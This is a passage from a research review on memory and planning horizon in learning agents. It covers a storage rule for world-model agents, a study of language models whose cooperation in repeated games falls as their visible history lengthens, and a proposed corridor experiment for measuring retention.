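
where e is the estimated chance that the prediction is wrong, V is the typical effect of an error on the agent's later answers, and H is the expected number of bits needed to store the code. The constant λ sets how much weight the system gives to saving space. When the system doesn't store a code, it later fills the gap with the world model's prediction.

In the corridor, the rule would store an evenly balanced cue if V is at least 2λ, because e is ½ and H is 1 bit. If the reward were on the left 95% of the time, e would be 0.05 and H about 0.29 bits, so V would have to be at least 5.7λ. The rule would never store random wallpaper patterns, however hard they are to predict, because their V is 0.

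On five tests of long-term memory, MemoWM answered an average of 42.4% of questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the best of 12 other systems. Not counting the world model itself, MemoWM stored about 6,000 bits per observation, less than half as much as any alternative. Most of the reduction came from the compact codes. On one test, they cut storage from 262,500 bits per observation to 6,200, and the world model cut it further to 4,300.

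The researchers also tried storing only the codes that were hardest to predict. This took 42% more space than the full rule to have the same effect on the answers. Choosing codes at random took 33% more, so surprise alone is a poor guide to what an agent should remember.

Larger world models reduced the storage needed for each experience, from about 4,510 bits to 4,070 on one test. But a larger model itself takes up more space, so it reduces total storage only if the agent will store many experiences. The model size that minimised total storage rose from about half a million parameters for 10,000 steps of experience to 29 million for much longer records.

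MemoWM shows why a more capable agent might keep a smaller record of its past. It doesn't show that agents prefer to store less, because engineers chose the storage rule. Counting the bits an agent stores could also underestimate how much it retains, since it can recover some past events by combining stored facts with what it knows about the world.

### When a longer history makes cooperation harder

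Memory can also affect how an agent plans. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play repeated games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. In each game, a player can gain in the current round by being selfish, but the players do better in the long run if they all cooperate. The researchers tested seven models on four games and let them see between 0 and 80 earlier rounds.

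The models' instructions were to maximise their long-term reward, and included the probability of another round. A probability of 99%, for example, gives an effective horizon of 100 rounds. The experiment therefore varied the models' memory while keeping the stated horizon the same.

The models often cooperated little when given no history, and much more when given the last one or two rounds. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80. Some declines were smaller, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 37.8% to 34.8% in the trust game.

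Liu and colleagues argue that long histories weaken forward-looking reasoning. They compared how often the models' written reasoning used words about the long term with how often it used words about risk or past events. With 80 rounds of history, the forward-looking share was 0.50 in the combinations where cooperation stayed high and 0.34 in the others.

To test the explanation, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate rather than to look further ahead.

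Another result is harder to explain by a loss of foresight. In one game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100% of the time when it gave only its decision. If cooperation depended on written reasoning about the future, removing that reasoning shouldn't have increased cooperation. The researchers suggest that the models' reasoning often lists past betrayals, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

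The content of the history also mattered. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of cooperation, the models cooperated much more, although their histories were just as long.

The researchers chose how much history each model saw, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would keep more or less history if the amount weren't fixed. It concerns how memory affects planning, while the storage rule concerns the reverse effect.

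### How to measure the effect of the horizon

None of these results compares how much agents trained with different horizons retain about their past. Other studies varied the horizon but didn't measure retention. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents with different discount factors but fixed what they could remember. Kang and colleagues varied the look-ahead depth of planners that managed their own memories, but reported how much reward the planners earned rather than what they remembered.

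A direct test would train otherwise identical agents on the same task with several different horizons, then decode past states from their memories. The ten-step corridor would be a good place to start. A small penalty for standing still would give even a myopic agent a reason to walk to the junction. At each step, a decoder would estimate the probability that the cue had been left or right. Its average error on new runs, in bits, sets a minimum for retention:

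I(X; M) ≥ H(X) − average decoding loss.

The experiment should include both a memory that the agent controls and one that training shapes. With the first, the agent would decide at each step whether to keep the cue, and would receive a penalty of 0.01 each time it kept it. The storage rule predicts that the agent will keep the cue only if γ is above about 0.78.

In the second version, the agent would have a recurrent memory with no storage penalty. The reward for the turn is immediate, so it affects training even at γ = 0. Backpropagation through time carries the resulting corrections back to earlier steps, and γ doesn't reduce them. If those corrections reach the start of the corridor, even a myopic agent should be able to learn to keep the cue. If they stop after five steps, no agent should learn to do so reliably, whatever its γ.

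| Memory in a ten-step corridor | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides, penalty of 0.01 per step | drops cue | drops cue | keeps cue | keeps cue |
| Recurrent, corrections reach the start | keeps cue | keeps cue | keeps cue | keeps cue |
| Recurrent, corrections stop after 5 steps | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |

These predictions apply to agents that learn successfully, but changing γ can also affect how stable training is, so each setting would need many training runs. A third version could test look-ahead depth by letting a planner control the memory and varying only how many steps it searches.

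The test would also need several controls. All the agents should follow the same path while the researchers record their memories, because a memory has more time to fade if the agent wanders. An untrained network should follow that path too, since even random weights can preserve some trace of the cue. A second cue that never affects the reward would show whether an agent keeps only useful information or keeps everything.

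Decoding can't show whether the agent uses the information in its memory. To test this, researchers could swap the memories of two agents just before the junction, one that had seen the left cue and one that had seen the right. If each agent then turned the way the other would have, the memory must have guided the turn.

The same approach could measure how much information agents keep in their surroundings. If the agents could mark the floor, a second decoder could estimate the cue from the corridor alone after the agent had left. Comparing the two decoders would show whether an agent with a shorter horizon loses the cue or stores it in the corridor, where the agent can find it again.
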